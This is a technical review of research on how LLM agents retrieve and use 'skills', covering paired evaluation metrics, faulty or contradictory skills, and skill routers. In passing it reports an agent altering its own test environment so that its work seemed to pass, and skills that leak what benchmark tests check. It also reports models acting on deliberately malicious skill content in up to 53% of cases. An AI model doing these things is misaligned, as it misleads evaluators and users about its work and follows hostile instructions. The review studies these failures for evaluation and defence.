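A common way to judge chosen skills is to compare a model's success rate on tasks where it fetched a skill with its rate on tasks where it didn't. This comparison is subject to selection bias because the model's own choices determine which tasks fall in each group, and one group may be much easier than the other.

Suppose a model attempts 80 tasks. It fetches skills for 40 of them, mostly easy ones, and solves 28, or 70%. It fetches nothing for the other 40, which are harder, and solves 20, or 50%. The usual comparison shows a success rate 20 points higher on the tasks with fetched skills. But the model might have solved 32 of the first 40 tasks without any skills, in which case it did worse with skills.

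The bias can also make skills look less helpful than they are. A model that searches for skills only when a task looks hard will have a low success rate on the tasks where it fetches one, even if the skills help.

### Comparing each task with itself

Cho and Park therefore compare two runs of the same task. They call their measure the Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect, or RAE:

```
RAE = (b − c) / n
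```

Here n is the number of tasks for which the model fetched at least one skill. Of those tasks, b is the number the model failed without skills but solved with them, and c is the number it solved without skills but failed with them.

If b is 3 and c is 7 in the invented example, RAE is (3 − 7)/40, or −10 points, which matches the fall from 32 solved tasks to 28.

Results can also change on the 40 skipped tasks, because models vary from run to run and because the offer of a search tool may affect how they work. If four of those tasks went from failure to success and two went the other way, the paired effect there would be +5 points. The overall effect weights each group by its share of the tasks:

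```
overall = (40/80 × −10) + (40/80 × 5) = −2.5 points
```

The overall effect is the figure to use when deciding whether to offer the tool, because RAE covers only the tasks where the model fetched something.

A record of successes with a skill can overstate how much the skill helped. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* put a skill's text directly into the prompt for 240 logic and medical-calculation tasks. The model solved 227 of them with the skill, but it solved 204 of those without the skill too. The skill turned 23 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.7 percentage points.

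### Seventeen models and two small libraries

Cho and Park tested 17 models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, using their own simple test program. The tasks came from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short Python exercises, and from Math500, a set of mathematics problems. They drew three samples of 80 tasks from MBPP+.

The coding library had nine skills and the mathematics library had eight. Both covered standard techniques, such as searching a sorted list or checking an answer by substituting it back into the equation.

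The models had a search tool and an instruction to use it if they thought it could help, rather than the list of skills they would see in Claude Code or Codex. Each search returned the full text of the three skills that best matched the model's query by keyword, and a model could search up to three times. So the model chose whether to search and what to search for, but the keyword search picked the skills. The library had only nine coding skills, so every search returned a third of them, and most of the results were probably irrelevant.

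### Opposite conclusions from the same runs

Four of the models fetched no skills for the coding tasks. For the other 13 models, each tested on four sets of coding tasks, the usual comparison and RAE had opposite signs in 17 of 52 cases. The usual comparison was positive and RAE was negative in ten of these cases, and the reverse was true in the other seven. Some of the disagreements are trivial. For example, GLM4-32B's RAE of −1.4 on one sample amounts to about one task.

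These four results, one of them from Math500, are larger:

| Model and tasks | Usual comparison | RAE | b | c | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+, first sample | +31.6 | −9.1 | 3 | 10 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+, third sample | +46.2 | −23.1 | 1 | 19 | 78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Math500 | +14.2 | −39.4 | 3 | 42 | 99 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 | +15.5 | 13 | 2 | 71 |

The +31.6 in the first row depends on only three tasks. DeepSeek fetched skills for 77 of the 80 tasks, and the published figures imply that it solved 50 of those and one of the other three. If it had solved one more of those three, the usual comparison would have given −1.7. Apart from selection bias, then, the usual comparison is also unreliable when a model fetches skills for almost every task, because hardly any skipped tasks remain to compare with.

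The −9.1 is also somewhat uncertain, since a split as uneven as 3 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. But across the three MBPP+ samples combined, DeepSeek gained 8 tasks and lost 45, which chance can't plausibly explain. Qwen3-235B's gain on HumanEval+ is also unlikely to be due to chance.

### When the search returns nothing useful

DeepSeek clearly did worse when it could search for skills, but the skills may not have been the cause. Cho and Park tested this by changing what the search returned to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MBPP+. They had it return uninformative filler text, random skills that were genuine but irrelevant, or corrupted skills with deliberate errors.

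| What the search returned | DeepSeek: RAE | DeepSeek: overall | Gemini: RAE | Gemini: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | undefined | −10.0 | undefined | −15.4 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Random skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Corrupted skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

Cho and Park conclude that poor skill text can't be the only reason for the losses. The row for empty searches supports the stronger conclusion that most of the damage seems to come from having the search tool or using it, since DeepSeek still lost 10 points and Gemini lost 15 with no skill text. RAE can't measure these losses because it is undefined when a model fetches nothing.

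The mathematics results show the same pattern. Llama-3.3-70B lost 39.4 points on the Math500 tasks where it fetched skills and 42.1 points overall, which implies a loss of about 44 points on the tasks where it fetched nothing. Qwen2.5-7B never fetched a skill for a Math500 task and still scored 65.8 points lower when it had the tool. Perhaps some models wrote search requests in a form that the software couldn't read, or ended with a search request instead of an answer.

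Corrupted skills did no more harm than normal ones, which suggests that the models weren't following the text. Errors in skills could still harm an agent that does follow them.

The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the normal results come from three different samples of 80 tasks, while each control used a single sample three times. On the tasks they shared, Gemini scored 4 to 14 points lower with normal skills than with filler, while DeepSeek scored the same or slightly higher.

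### Skills that models fetched and then ignored

Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 label the 85 runs in which these two models fetched a normal skill and failed a task they had solved without one. They gave GPT-5.5 the task, the search, the skills and the answer, but not whether the answer was correct.

| Label | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the skill | 29 | 29 |
| Misapplied or overapplied it | 3 | 5 |
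| Used it appropriately | 6 | 4 |
| Answer in the wrong format | 7 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |

In about two thirds of these runs, the model fetched a skill and then solved the task in its own way. It misapplied the skill in fewer than one in ten. Ignoring a skill shouldn't make an answer wrong, so these labels fit the idea that something other than the skill's advice caused most of the losses.

Models also often ignored skills in runs that didn't go wrong. Gemini made no clear use of the skill in 78% of all runs in which it fetched one, about the same share as in the runs that went wrong. DeepSeek made no clear use of it in 55% of such runs overall and 69% of the failures, so ignoring the skill may be weakly linked to failure for that model.

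DeepSeek's RAE was −2.2 when it used the skill appropriately, −20.9 when it showed no clear use of it, and −53.3 when it misapplied it or got the format wrong. The Skill-Use benchmark showed a similar pattern, where partly following a skill was associated with worse results than having no skill. But the misapplied or wrong-format group had only 15 runs, and an answer in the wrong format will nearly always fail, whatever the skill contained.

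The labels are rough. Nine people relabelled 50 of the 85 runs, and their agreement scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more often (84% of the time) on whether the model had engaged with the skill at all, but the usual answer was no, which made agreement by chance likely. After allowing for chance, the score was 0.40.

### How luck gets into a paired comparison

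As in the Skill-Use comparison, pairing doesn't remove differences between runs of the same task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) gives an extreme example in which skills do nothing and every run succeeds or fails on a coin toss, but the model fetches a skill only in runs that are going to succeed. Every run with a fetched skill succeeds, and so do half of the separate runs without skills, so RAE is +50 points for a useless library. By the same logic, a model that searches mainly after it has gone wrong could have a strongly negative RAE.

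Cho and Park accept that RAE isn't an unbiased causal effect. They gave both runs of a task the same random seed, but Zhang points out that nobody knows how closely the shared seed ties the runs together once their prompts differ. The objection matters little for DeepSeek on MBPP+, because DeepSeek fetched skills for 97% of tasks and so had almost no room to be selective. It matters more for Llama on Math500, because Llama fetched skills for about 40% of tasks.

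Only the gap between b and c is evidence of an effect, so c alone doesn't show how many tasks the skills harmed. If a model has an even chance of solving each task, with or without skills, then about a quarter of the tasks will go from success to failure by luck, and about another quarter will go the other way.

### Easy tasks and uneven samples

The tasks in this experiment left little room for skills to help. In the first MBPP+ sample, DeepSeek solved about 57 of the 77 relevant tasks without a skill, so skills could have helped it solve at most about 20 more. A model that can write these short programs probably already knows how to search a sorted list. The SkillsBench tasks leave far more room for improvement.

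Most of the 17 models are also old or small by current standards, and they were tested with reasoning turned off. The performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the more recent models, changed little, with an RAE between −1.1 and +2.7 on all three benchmarks.

Samples of 80 tasks give unstable results. Mistral Small had an RAE of −9.0 on one MBPP+ sample and −45.5 on another. Even on a single sample, DeepSeek's RAE was −24.7 when the search returned one skill and −9.1 when it returned three or five.

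### Harder tasks and newer models

The results are more favourable to skills in *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026), which covers 486 tasks on financial documents and spreadsheets. Tank and Nama tested MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, each with three skill libraries. In total, 553 results went from failure to success with skills, and 324 went from success to failure.

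Sonnet's gain on the spreadsheet tasks was the clearest. Its pass rate rose from 70% to between 81% and 82%, and with each library it gained 59 to 66 tasks and lost 16 to 20. Most of the other gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The skills came from an analysis of the agents' own failures on these benchmarks, so they may suit the tasks unusually well.

Tank and Nama also found many changes in runs where the agent opened no skill, and they attribute some of these to the descriptions in the prompt. In one case, Sonnet calculated a customs-duty figure correctly when no skills were available, but gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, even though it opened none of their skills.

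That is suggestive, but all three runs share a single comparison run. If Sonnet usually gets this question wrong and was lucky in that run, the results would look the same. GPT-5.4-mini opened skills for at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet it gained 88 results and lost 73 across the three libraries. Run-to-run variation would produce nearly balanced gains and losses like these. Repeated runs with the skill files blocked, as in *MedSkill-E²*, would help settle whether the skills caused the changes.

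*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed 8,769 public SkillsBench runs from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Scores clearly rose with skills on 30 tasks. Average scores fell on 13 others, but none of those drops was clearly more than chance. With three runs per condition, the test could reliably detect only losses of about 24 points or more, even with results pooled across many models.

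Some of the apparent harm from skills is probably real. Zhang and Long selected the combinations of task and agent setup where skills seemed to hurt, then checked them on held-out runs. The average loss was still 6.9 points in those runs, down from 55.6 in the runs used for selection.

Part of the measured gain comes from skills that reveal what the tests check. In one earthquake task, the tests accept only distances calculated with a particular map projection, which is mentioned in the skill but not in the task. The skill raised scores on that task from 3.8% to 71.2%. Leaving out three tasks of this kind lowers the average gain from 17.6 points to 15.3.

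A developer might use paired results to decide when to load skills, for example only where the agent succeeds less than 80% of the time without them. On the recorded runs, this rule seemed to beat always loading skills by 2.7 points. But when Zhang and Long shuffled the records so that skills had no effect, the rule still seemed to gain 3.5 points. An agent with a 70% chance of success will pass all three of its runs about a third of the time, and this luck then looks like a benefit of leaving the skill out. On the held-back runs, the rule gained 0.02 points.

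## Faulty and unsuitable skills: when agents follow what they loaded

In Cho and Park's experiment, deliberate errors in skills did no extra harm, probably because the models mostly ignored the skills they fetched. An agent that does follow its skills is more prone to unchecked compliance, which means acting on a skill's instructions without testing them.

Progressive disclosure makes it easy for an agent to follow a faulty skill. The model chooses a skill from its description, so the full text already has authority when the model first reads it, and nothing in the agent loop makes the model judge the file before acting on it. A description such as "Calculates payroll deductions" can be accurate while step 4 of the file contains last year's tax rate.

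Following a skill can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The skill is sound, but the task calls for something else.
- The skill suits the task, but the agent applies it too rigidly, for example by copying an example's settings instead of the ones the user asked for.
- The skill contradicts itself, or its instructions don't match its scripts.
- The skill assumes a different model, harness or set of installed software.

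### Skills made from failed attempts

*Demystifying Agent Skills* tested what happens when a skill's content is bad. The researchers recorded successful and failed attempts at each task, and had a language model condense five of those attempts into a skill. Agents then tried the same task with that skill. In a second version, the model that wrote the skill didn't know which attempts had failed.

The table shows pass rates for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs per task. Without a skill, the model passed 59.4% of runs.

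| Attempts used to write the skill | Writer knew the outcomes | Writer didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 78.1% | 58.7% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| 5 failures | 51.6% | 38.7% |

Skills based on successful attempts raised the agent's score by about 16 points. Skills based only on failed attempts, written without knowledge of the outcomes, lowered it by 21 points. The agent could already do many of these tasks, so it probably replaced approaches that worked with worse ones from the skill.

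The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI are harder to interpret. When all five attempts had succeeded, the pass rate fell from 79.2% to 42.3% with the outcomes hidden. Hiding them should have made little difference in these cases, so something else probably differed between the two versions.

The paper also compared 528 matched sets of runs by GPT-5.3-Codex, drawn from three benchmarks. Agents passed 61.9% of runs with a skill, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with cleaned-up notes from the attempts the skill was based on. The difference between a skill and no help could easily be due to chance, but the skills did better than the notes.

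A language model then labelled how each run had gone. It judged that the agent had misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of the runs with a skill. This figure combines opposite faults, so it doesn't show how often agents followed a skill they should have questioned. The labels are also rough, since the same model labelled 10.4% of the runs without a skill as successes guided by one.

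### On the right subject, but wrong for the task

Plainly unsuitable skills seem to cause few failures, at least with a strong model. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on SkillsBench and on SWE-Skills-Bench, a similar benchmark built from software repositories. They attributed 125 failures to a skill because, in each case, another run of the same task passed with a different skill or with none.

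Only two of the 125 came from a skill that shouldn't have applied at all. In one such case, the agent had loaded a skill for building applications that answer questions by searching documents, but the task was to maintain a library that those applications use. The agent decided that the work was outside the skill's scope and left out example files that the task required.

In 86 cases, the skill was on topic, but the agent got a required part of the work wrong or left it out. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated (exports − imports) / GDP, so every value was 100 times too small. The run that passed also multiplied by 100.

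Another task required a program that let users change both its search and model settings. The example in the skill covered only the search settings, and the agent's program let users change only those. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents often treat a skill's examples and defaults as the task's requirements.

That conclusion rests mostly on comparisons between skills. In 87 of the 125 cases, the run that passed had a different skill. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues gave priority to the one with no skill, so the agent probably failed most of these 87 tasks without a skill too. These cases show that one skill was worse than another, but not that the agent would have done better without one.

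The other 38 cases are better evidence of harm, and they show a different pattern. In 17, the agent got a required part wrong or omitted it. In the remaining 21, it put its work in the wrong place, worked in the wrong software environment or misjudged whether the skill applied. When a skill made the agent fail a task that Opus could do without it, the agent often seems to have produced reasonable work, but not where the tests checked for it.

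A skill can also interfere with how an agent reads its sources. In one of Tank and Nama's tests, MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode had to find the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Both runs used the correct method:

```
without skills:  549 − 407 = 142  (correct)
with skills:     949 − 407 = 542
```

Tank and Nama attribute the error to a skill for navigating documents, which they think sent the agent to the wrong figure. They give a similar explanation for 59 of 81 such failures on financial documents. But 549 and 949 differ by one digit, so the agent may have misread the right figure. A single author assigned the labels, and each condition had one run per task, so the count of 59 is rough.

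An agent that follows a skill rigidly can waste effort even when it succeeds, for example by working through a long checklist suited to a major release when making a one-line fix. Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which two runs passed, but the one with the skill under examination took longer and used more tokens, with time, tokens or both more than doubling. Extra steps were the main cause in 114 of these cases, and in 67 of those, the agent repeatedly tested and checked its work after the main task was done.

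### Skills that contradict themselves

Skills often contain contradictions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, examined 488 public skills from GitHub and confirmed at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of them. The rate was almost as high, at 64.4%, among the SkillsBench skills, which experts chose.

The `d3-visualization` skill, for example, names version 6 of the D3 graphics library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. It also requires the agent to sort data into a fixed order before drawing a chart, but one of its example scripts doesn't sort the data.

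Neither fault has to cause any trouble. An agent might install the newer version and never run the script. To measure the effect of such faults, Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each designed to lead the agent to one inconsistency in a GitHub skill. They also made a repaired copy of each skill, changing as little as possible. Three models each attempted every task three times with no skill, with the faulty skill and with the repaired one. (The paper doesn't name the harness, which was the same for all the runs.)

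| Model | No skill | Faulty skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Each score is the average share of a task's checks that the agent's work passed. All three models did much better with a faulty skill than with none, so one error doesn't make a skill worthless. The tasks exaggerate this benefit somewhat, because the researchers made sure they took a lot of work without the skill.

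Repairing the fault clearly helped Haiku, whose score rose on 30 tasks and fell on 9. DeepSeek's score rose on 13 tasks and fell on 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues then compared each run that used the faulty skill with one that used the repaired copy, looking at the checks affected by the fault:

| What happened with the faulty skill | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
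|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the fault and failed | 44 | 35 | 18 |
| Ran into the fault but passed | 40 | 33 | 82 |
| Read the skill but avoided the faulty part | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| Failed with both versions | 40 | 43 | 20 |
| Used the faulty part with no effect | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Never read the skill | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Across all 441 pairs, agents followed the fault and failed in 22%, overcame it in 35%, and avoided the faulty part in another 8%. The tasks steered agents towards the faults, so these aren't the rates to expect in ordinary work.

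The study doesn't show how often agents noticed a fault. Its categories come from logs and test results, so an agent that spotted a contradiction and one that got past it by luck would both count as recoveries.

DeepSeek, which performed best of the three without a skill, was also the best at recovering. But Qwen, which performed worst, followed faults less often than Haiku, partly because it failed more tasks with either version. Three small or inexpensive models are too few to establish how a model's ability affects its response to faults.

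Fan and colleagues report that almost all the benefit of repairs came from runs in which the agent had followed the fault and failed as a result. This is partly true by definition, because a run counts as one of these only if an affected check failed with the faulty skill and passed with the repaired one.

The type of fault is more useful for deciding what to fix first. Of the 97 failures from following a fault, 41 involved instructions that described something the skill's code didn't do. When instructions and code plainly conflicted about what should happen, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. An agent can see a conflict by reading both, but may discover a missing feature only by testing the result.

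### Skills written for another model or machine

A skill can be correct but too hard for the model that loads it. *SkVM* (Le Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making presentations that recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill. Devstral-small, running in OpenCode, mistook the library for a command-line program and kept trying to run it with commands that didn't work. Without the skill, the same model used a Python library and scored 95.

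Devstral had a good method of its own but dropped it because the skill recommended another. Its log would show that it correctly chose and opened a relevant skill, then tried hard to follow instructions.

Such losses were more common in weaker models. Across eight models, skills lowered the score on 15% of tasks; the figure was 7% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B. In a minimal harness that put the skill directly into the prompt, Qwen3-30B did worse with the skill than without it in 11 of 14 task categories.

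Missing software causes similar trouble. On two tasks, Chen and colleagues removed a library that the skill needed. The success rates of two Qwen models fell to between 33% and 67%, and they generated two to four times as much text while trying to work around the problem. Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time by installing the library, but it generated 56–69% more text.

Installing software can cause a failure. In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write a new module in a repository containing an old version of openpyxl, a library for Excel files. The agent decided the old version was incompatible, installed a newer one elsewhere and tested its module there. The benchmark's tests used the repository's version, so the module failed. In the successful run, the agent instead fixed an outdated line in the repository.

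SkVM tries to prevent these mismatches by rewriting each skill for a particular model and harness. It first tests the pair on 26 basic abilities, such as running commands or following a procedure with branches. If the model has trouble with relative file paths, for instance, SkVM replaces them with full paths. With SkVM, skills lowered the score on 4.5% of tasks, down from 15%. SkVM also revises skills after failures on similar tasks, and part of the improvement may come from these revisions, which the original skills did not receive.

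### When should an agent override a skill?

An agent that followed its skills less readily would avoid some of these failures, but it would also override good skills, which agents already do. Atria-Dawn-Preview read the correct rule for a delta gap and then used the formula it remembered instead, and even the best models in the Skill-Use benchmark left out over a third of what a skill required.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* describes a case where deferring to the skill helped. The task was to speed up an online shop's checkout, which needed three pieces of data from other services. One of them, the customer's profile, could be requested only after another had arrived. An agent working from notes waited for the two independent requests to finish before requesting the profile. This common pattern took 915 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit of 800.

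The agent that followed the skill's advice started each request as soon as the data it depended on was ready, which cut the time to about 712 milliseconds. An agent confident in the usual pattern would have had little reason to depart from it.

The right response depends on what the skill conflicts with. If the user asks for percentages and the skill's example gives plain ratios, the agent should follow the request, and it can see this without judging the skill's quality. If the skill conflicts with the model's usual habit, the agent should normally follow the skill, since someone may have written it to change that habit. If the skill contradicts its own scripts, the agent can't follow both, so it has to test them or ask the user.

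This ordering would have prevented the net-exports error and the missing model settings. It wouldn't have helped Devstral, because the skill conflicted with Devstral's own habit, which worked better. It also doesn't settle what to do about an outdated tax rate, since the agent would have to notice the newer rate and work out which source to trust.

Dong and colleagues suggest software that would extract a task's requirements, such as file paths and output formats, and warn when a loaded skill conflicts with them. They haven't built or tested it. Such a checker could catch conflicts with the request, but not errors on points the request leaves open.

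### Checks that don't rely on the agent

Some protections work whether or not the model judges a skill correctly. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, writes that "prompt instructions are not controls." A skill can contain the rule "Never commit failing tests", but the agent may skip it. An automatic gate that runs the tests and rejects the change if they fail works even when the agent skips the rule.

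Simple checks could have caught several of the failures above. A program can confirm that a file exists at the path the user gave, or compare one calculated percentage with a known value. Software tests should run in a clean copy of the project that the agent can't alter. In the openpyxl case, the agent tested its work only in an environment it had changed. Before loading a skill, SkVM runs a script that checks for missing software and installs it.

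Permissions limit the damage when a check misses something. An operator can protect files from editing, block network access or require a person's approval before the agent deploys software. But permissions can't make an answer correct, so a payroll agent with exactly the right access can still apply the wrong tax rate.

Teams can also test a skill before installing it. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) presents SkillAudit, a system that writes three tasks for a skill and runs an agent on each with and without the skill. Across 226 public skills, GPT-5.4 in Codex met 94.6% of the tasks' requirements with the skills and 76.3% without them. A language model scores the results, so the check still depends on a model's judgement, though not the working agent's. The tasks are based on the skill's stated uses, so they can't show what happens when an agent loads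 it for something else.

Some skills are deliberately malicious, and models vary in how reliably they avoid following them. When SkillAudit tested risky content in public skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code acted on it in 23% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in Codex did so in 53%.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. One of Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tasks asked for a list of entries beginning with "PK". GPT-5.4-mini, with skills available in Codex, wrote a correct formula using Excel's AGGREGATE function. The scoring program couldn't calculate that function, so it treated all nine cells as empty and failed the task. Tank and Nama then used a full spreadsheet program to recalculate 663 failed results that contained formulas, and 226 were correct. A team that relied on the original scores would have blamed the skills for many scoring errors.

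## SkillRouter and GAVEL: moving the choice out of the prompt

An agent that picks skills from a list in its prompt has to judge each one by a short description while also doing the task. A router outside the prompt can use each skill's full text and choose before the agent has to. SkillRouter, from March 2026, does this with two small search models. GAVEL, from September 2026, uses the agent's own model but reads the choice from its internal calculations.

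### What a search loses without the full text

*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 75 SkillsBench tasks and a pool of about 80,000 skills, most of them public. A harder version of the pool adds 780 distractors written by a language model. For a task that needs `speech-to-text`, one distractor is `video-subtitle-sync`, which adjusts subtitle timing but can't transcribe anything.

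Their main measure is top-choice accuracy, the share of tasks for which the router ranks a relevant skill first. On the 51 tasks with several relevant skills, ranking any one of those skills first counts.

They began with existing search models from the Qwen3 family. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find the skills whose numbers are closest to the task's. A reranker is slower but more careful, since it reads the task and one candidate skill together and scores the match. All of these models did far worse when they had only names and descriptions:

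| Search method | Full text included | Names and descriptions only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model | 56.0% | 18.7% | 37.3 points |
| Large embedding model | 64.0% | 25.3% | 38.7 points |
| Large embedding model and reranker | 68.0% | 24.0% | 44.0 points |

The median description in the pool has 21 words, while the median skill text has 704.

Better descriptions recover much of the lost accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini wrote new descriptions of 40 to 60 words from the full text of each relevant skill, without access to the tasks. Top-choice accuracy rose from about 25% to between 53% and 61%, still 7 to 21 points below a search of the full text. This test overstates the gain because the other skills in the pool kept their old descriptions. Training also helps. A small embedding model trained only on names and descriptions reached 51.3%, compared with 65.3% for the same model trained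 on full text.

The labels may also exaggerate the loss. Public collections contain many near-copies, and a router that returns an unlabelled copy of the right skill is marked wrong. Chen and colleagues, who built GAVEL, had Qwen3-32B choose from 20 candidates on the same 75 tasks. By the original labels, it was right 54.7% of the time with names and descriptions and 58.7% with full texts. When a judge model gave credit for equally suitable skills, both scores rose to 90.7%. On this benchmark, full text seems to matter mainly for finding good candidates among 80,000 skills, and much less for choosing among the final 20.

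### How SkillRouter chooses

SkillRouter combines an embedding model and a reranker, each with 0.6 billion parameters:

1. Before any task arrives, the embedding model processes each skill's name, description and the first 2,500 characters of its text.
2. When a task arrives, the same model processes it, and a search finds the 20 closest skills.
3. The reranker reads the task with each of the 20 and puts them in order.

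Zheng and colleagues trained the embedding model on about 38,000 requests that GPT-4o-mini had written for particular skills. Each request came with ten wrong skills, many of them chosen because they were easy to mistake for the right one. About 10% of the wrong skills were so close to the right one that they probably did the same job, and removing them raised the embedding model's accuracy by 4 points. The reranker's training mattered more. SkillRouter reached 74.0% when the reranker learned to compare the 20 candidates with each other, but 43.3% when it learned to judge each one separately.

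SkillRouter's 74.0% is an average over both versions of the pool. The large untrained models scored 68.0%, a difference of nine trials out of 150, and those 150 trials are 75 tasks counted once for each version. On a second benchmark of 256 requests, SkillRouter led by one request. Its advantage is therefore mostly that it is smaller and faster. It has a thirteenth of the large models' parameters and takes about half a second per task, compared with their 2.9 seconds.

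SkillRouter is also no better than the large models at finding every skill a task needs. On tasks with several relevant skills, it ranked all of them in its top ten 35.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the large models.

Some failures occur because finding the right skill takes reasoning that a search doesn't do. One task was to look for fraud in images of invoices, and the relevant skill extracts tables from PDFs. The search returned tools for fraud detection and image classification because the request included nothing about tables.

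### The effect on task success

Zheng and colleagues also ran four models in Claude Code (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) on the 75 tasks, three times each. The agents received the names and descriptions of the skills a router had picked, but still had to open the skills themselves.

| Skills offered | Tasks passed, one skill offered | Tasks passed, ten skills offered |
|---|---|---|
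| Picked by the large untrained models | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| Picked by SkillRouter | 27.6% | 27.8% |

The agents passed 14.9% of runs with no skills and 32.7% with exactly the relevant skills. Either router therefore delivered more than half of that improvement, and the choice between them made little difference.

With one skill offered, SkillRouter led the untrained models by 16 passes out of 900 runs. It gained 21 passes on two tasks and was five behind on the other 73. The first task was to check a project's software for known security flaws. All 12 runs failed when the untrained models picked a general skill about dependency security, and all 12 passed when SkillRouter picked the skill for the offline scanner that the task called for. The second was to index a spoken video tutorial. The untrained models picked `video-explorer` and all 12 runs failed, while SkillRouter picked `speech-to-text`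 and 9 of 12 passed.

A longer shortlist isn't always better. Opus 4.6 passed 32.4% of runs with SkillRouter's first choice alone and 27.6% with its top ten, although most of the tasks have several relevant skills.

### Skills that don't belong together

A router that scores skills one by one can return two that do the same job, or two that make no sense together. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the R3-Skill benchmark around this problem in *Skill Is Not Document*. They gave a language model groups of two or three similar skills, and it either wrote a request that needed all of them or rejected the group. It accepted a skill for generating infrastructure code paired with one for publishing to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It rejected "Code Review" with "Systematic Code Review" because one was enough, and a Rust skill with a Go skill because one request would rarely involve both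 programming languages.

The model accepted 56.3% of the pairs and 36.5% of the groups of three. A rejection shows only that the model couldn't find a natural request for both skills, not that the skills conflict.

Wang, Wen and colleagues then trained a reranker to place the rejected companions below the skills that a request needed. Under their strictest measure, the needed skills must take exactly the top places, so if a request needs two, they must rank first and second. The new system achieved this for 33.3% of requests that needed several skills, compared with 29.5% when the rejected groups were left out of training and 24.4% for the best rival reranker, SkillRouter's, on the same candidates. However, the new system's top choice was right 75.4% of the time overall.

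The improvement is modest, and the reranker still scores each skill separately. This means it can't detect when its first two choices duplicate each other, though it can learn that a skill is usually superfluous for a certain kind of request. *Beyond Top-k Skill Retrieval* (2026) adds a step that favours candidates unlike those already chosen. Among requests that need several skills, this raised the share with all of them in the top ten from 42.4% to 43.2%. R3-Skill's tests also measure only the ranking, so they don't show whether an agent does better work with a complete set.

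On R3-Skill's requests, SkillRouter's embedding model was right 22.1% of the time, while the untrained model it came from was right 43.1% of the time. *SkillRep* (2026) found the same reversal on another benchmark, SRA-Bench. Training on one collection of skills evidently made the model worse on others, so a company with its own skills should test a trained router on them before relying on it.

### Letting a strong model search the files

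A developer can also skip the trained router and have a general model search the skill folder for keywords and open promising files. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SkillRouter's 75 tasks with the harder pool of 79,141 skills. The models ran in Codex with read-only access to the folder.

| Router | Top choice relevant | All relevant skills in the top ten | Cost per task |
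|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | 65.3% | 46.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 62.7% | $0.158 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 54.7% | $0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.0% | 34.7% | $0.076 |

GPT-5.5 leads SkillRouter by only four tasks in the first column, and Zheng and colleagues reported a higher SkillRouter score on this pool, 72.0%, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 12-task lead in finding every relevant skill is much more convincing.

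GPT-5.5's entire lead came from tasks with several relevant skills, where it found the full set 52.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for SkillRouter. This is probably again because GPT-5.5 can search for each part of a task separately. On the 24 tasks with only one relevant skill, SkillRouter had it in the top ten 22 times, and GPT-5.5 did 20 times.

The cost hardly depends on the size of the library. GPT-5.5 cost 14 cents per task with 1,000 skills and 16 cents with 79,141. Smaller models perform less well as the library grows. GPT-5.4 mini did much better than SkillRouter with 1,000 skills but much worse with the full pool.

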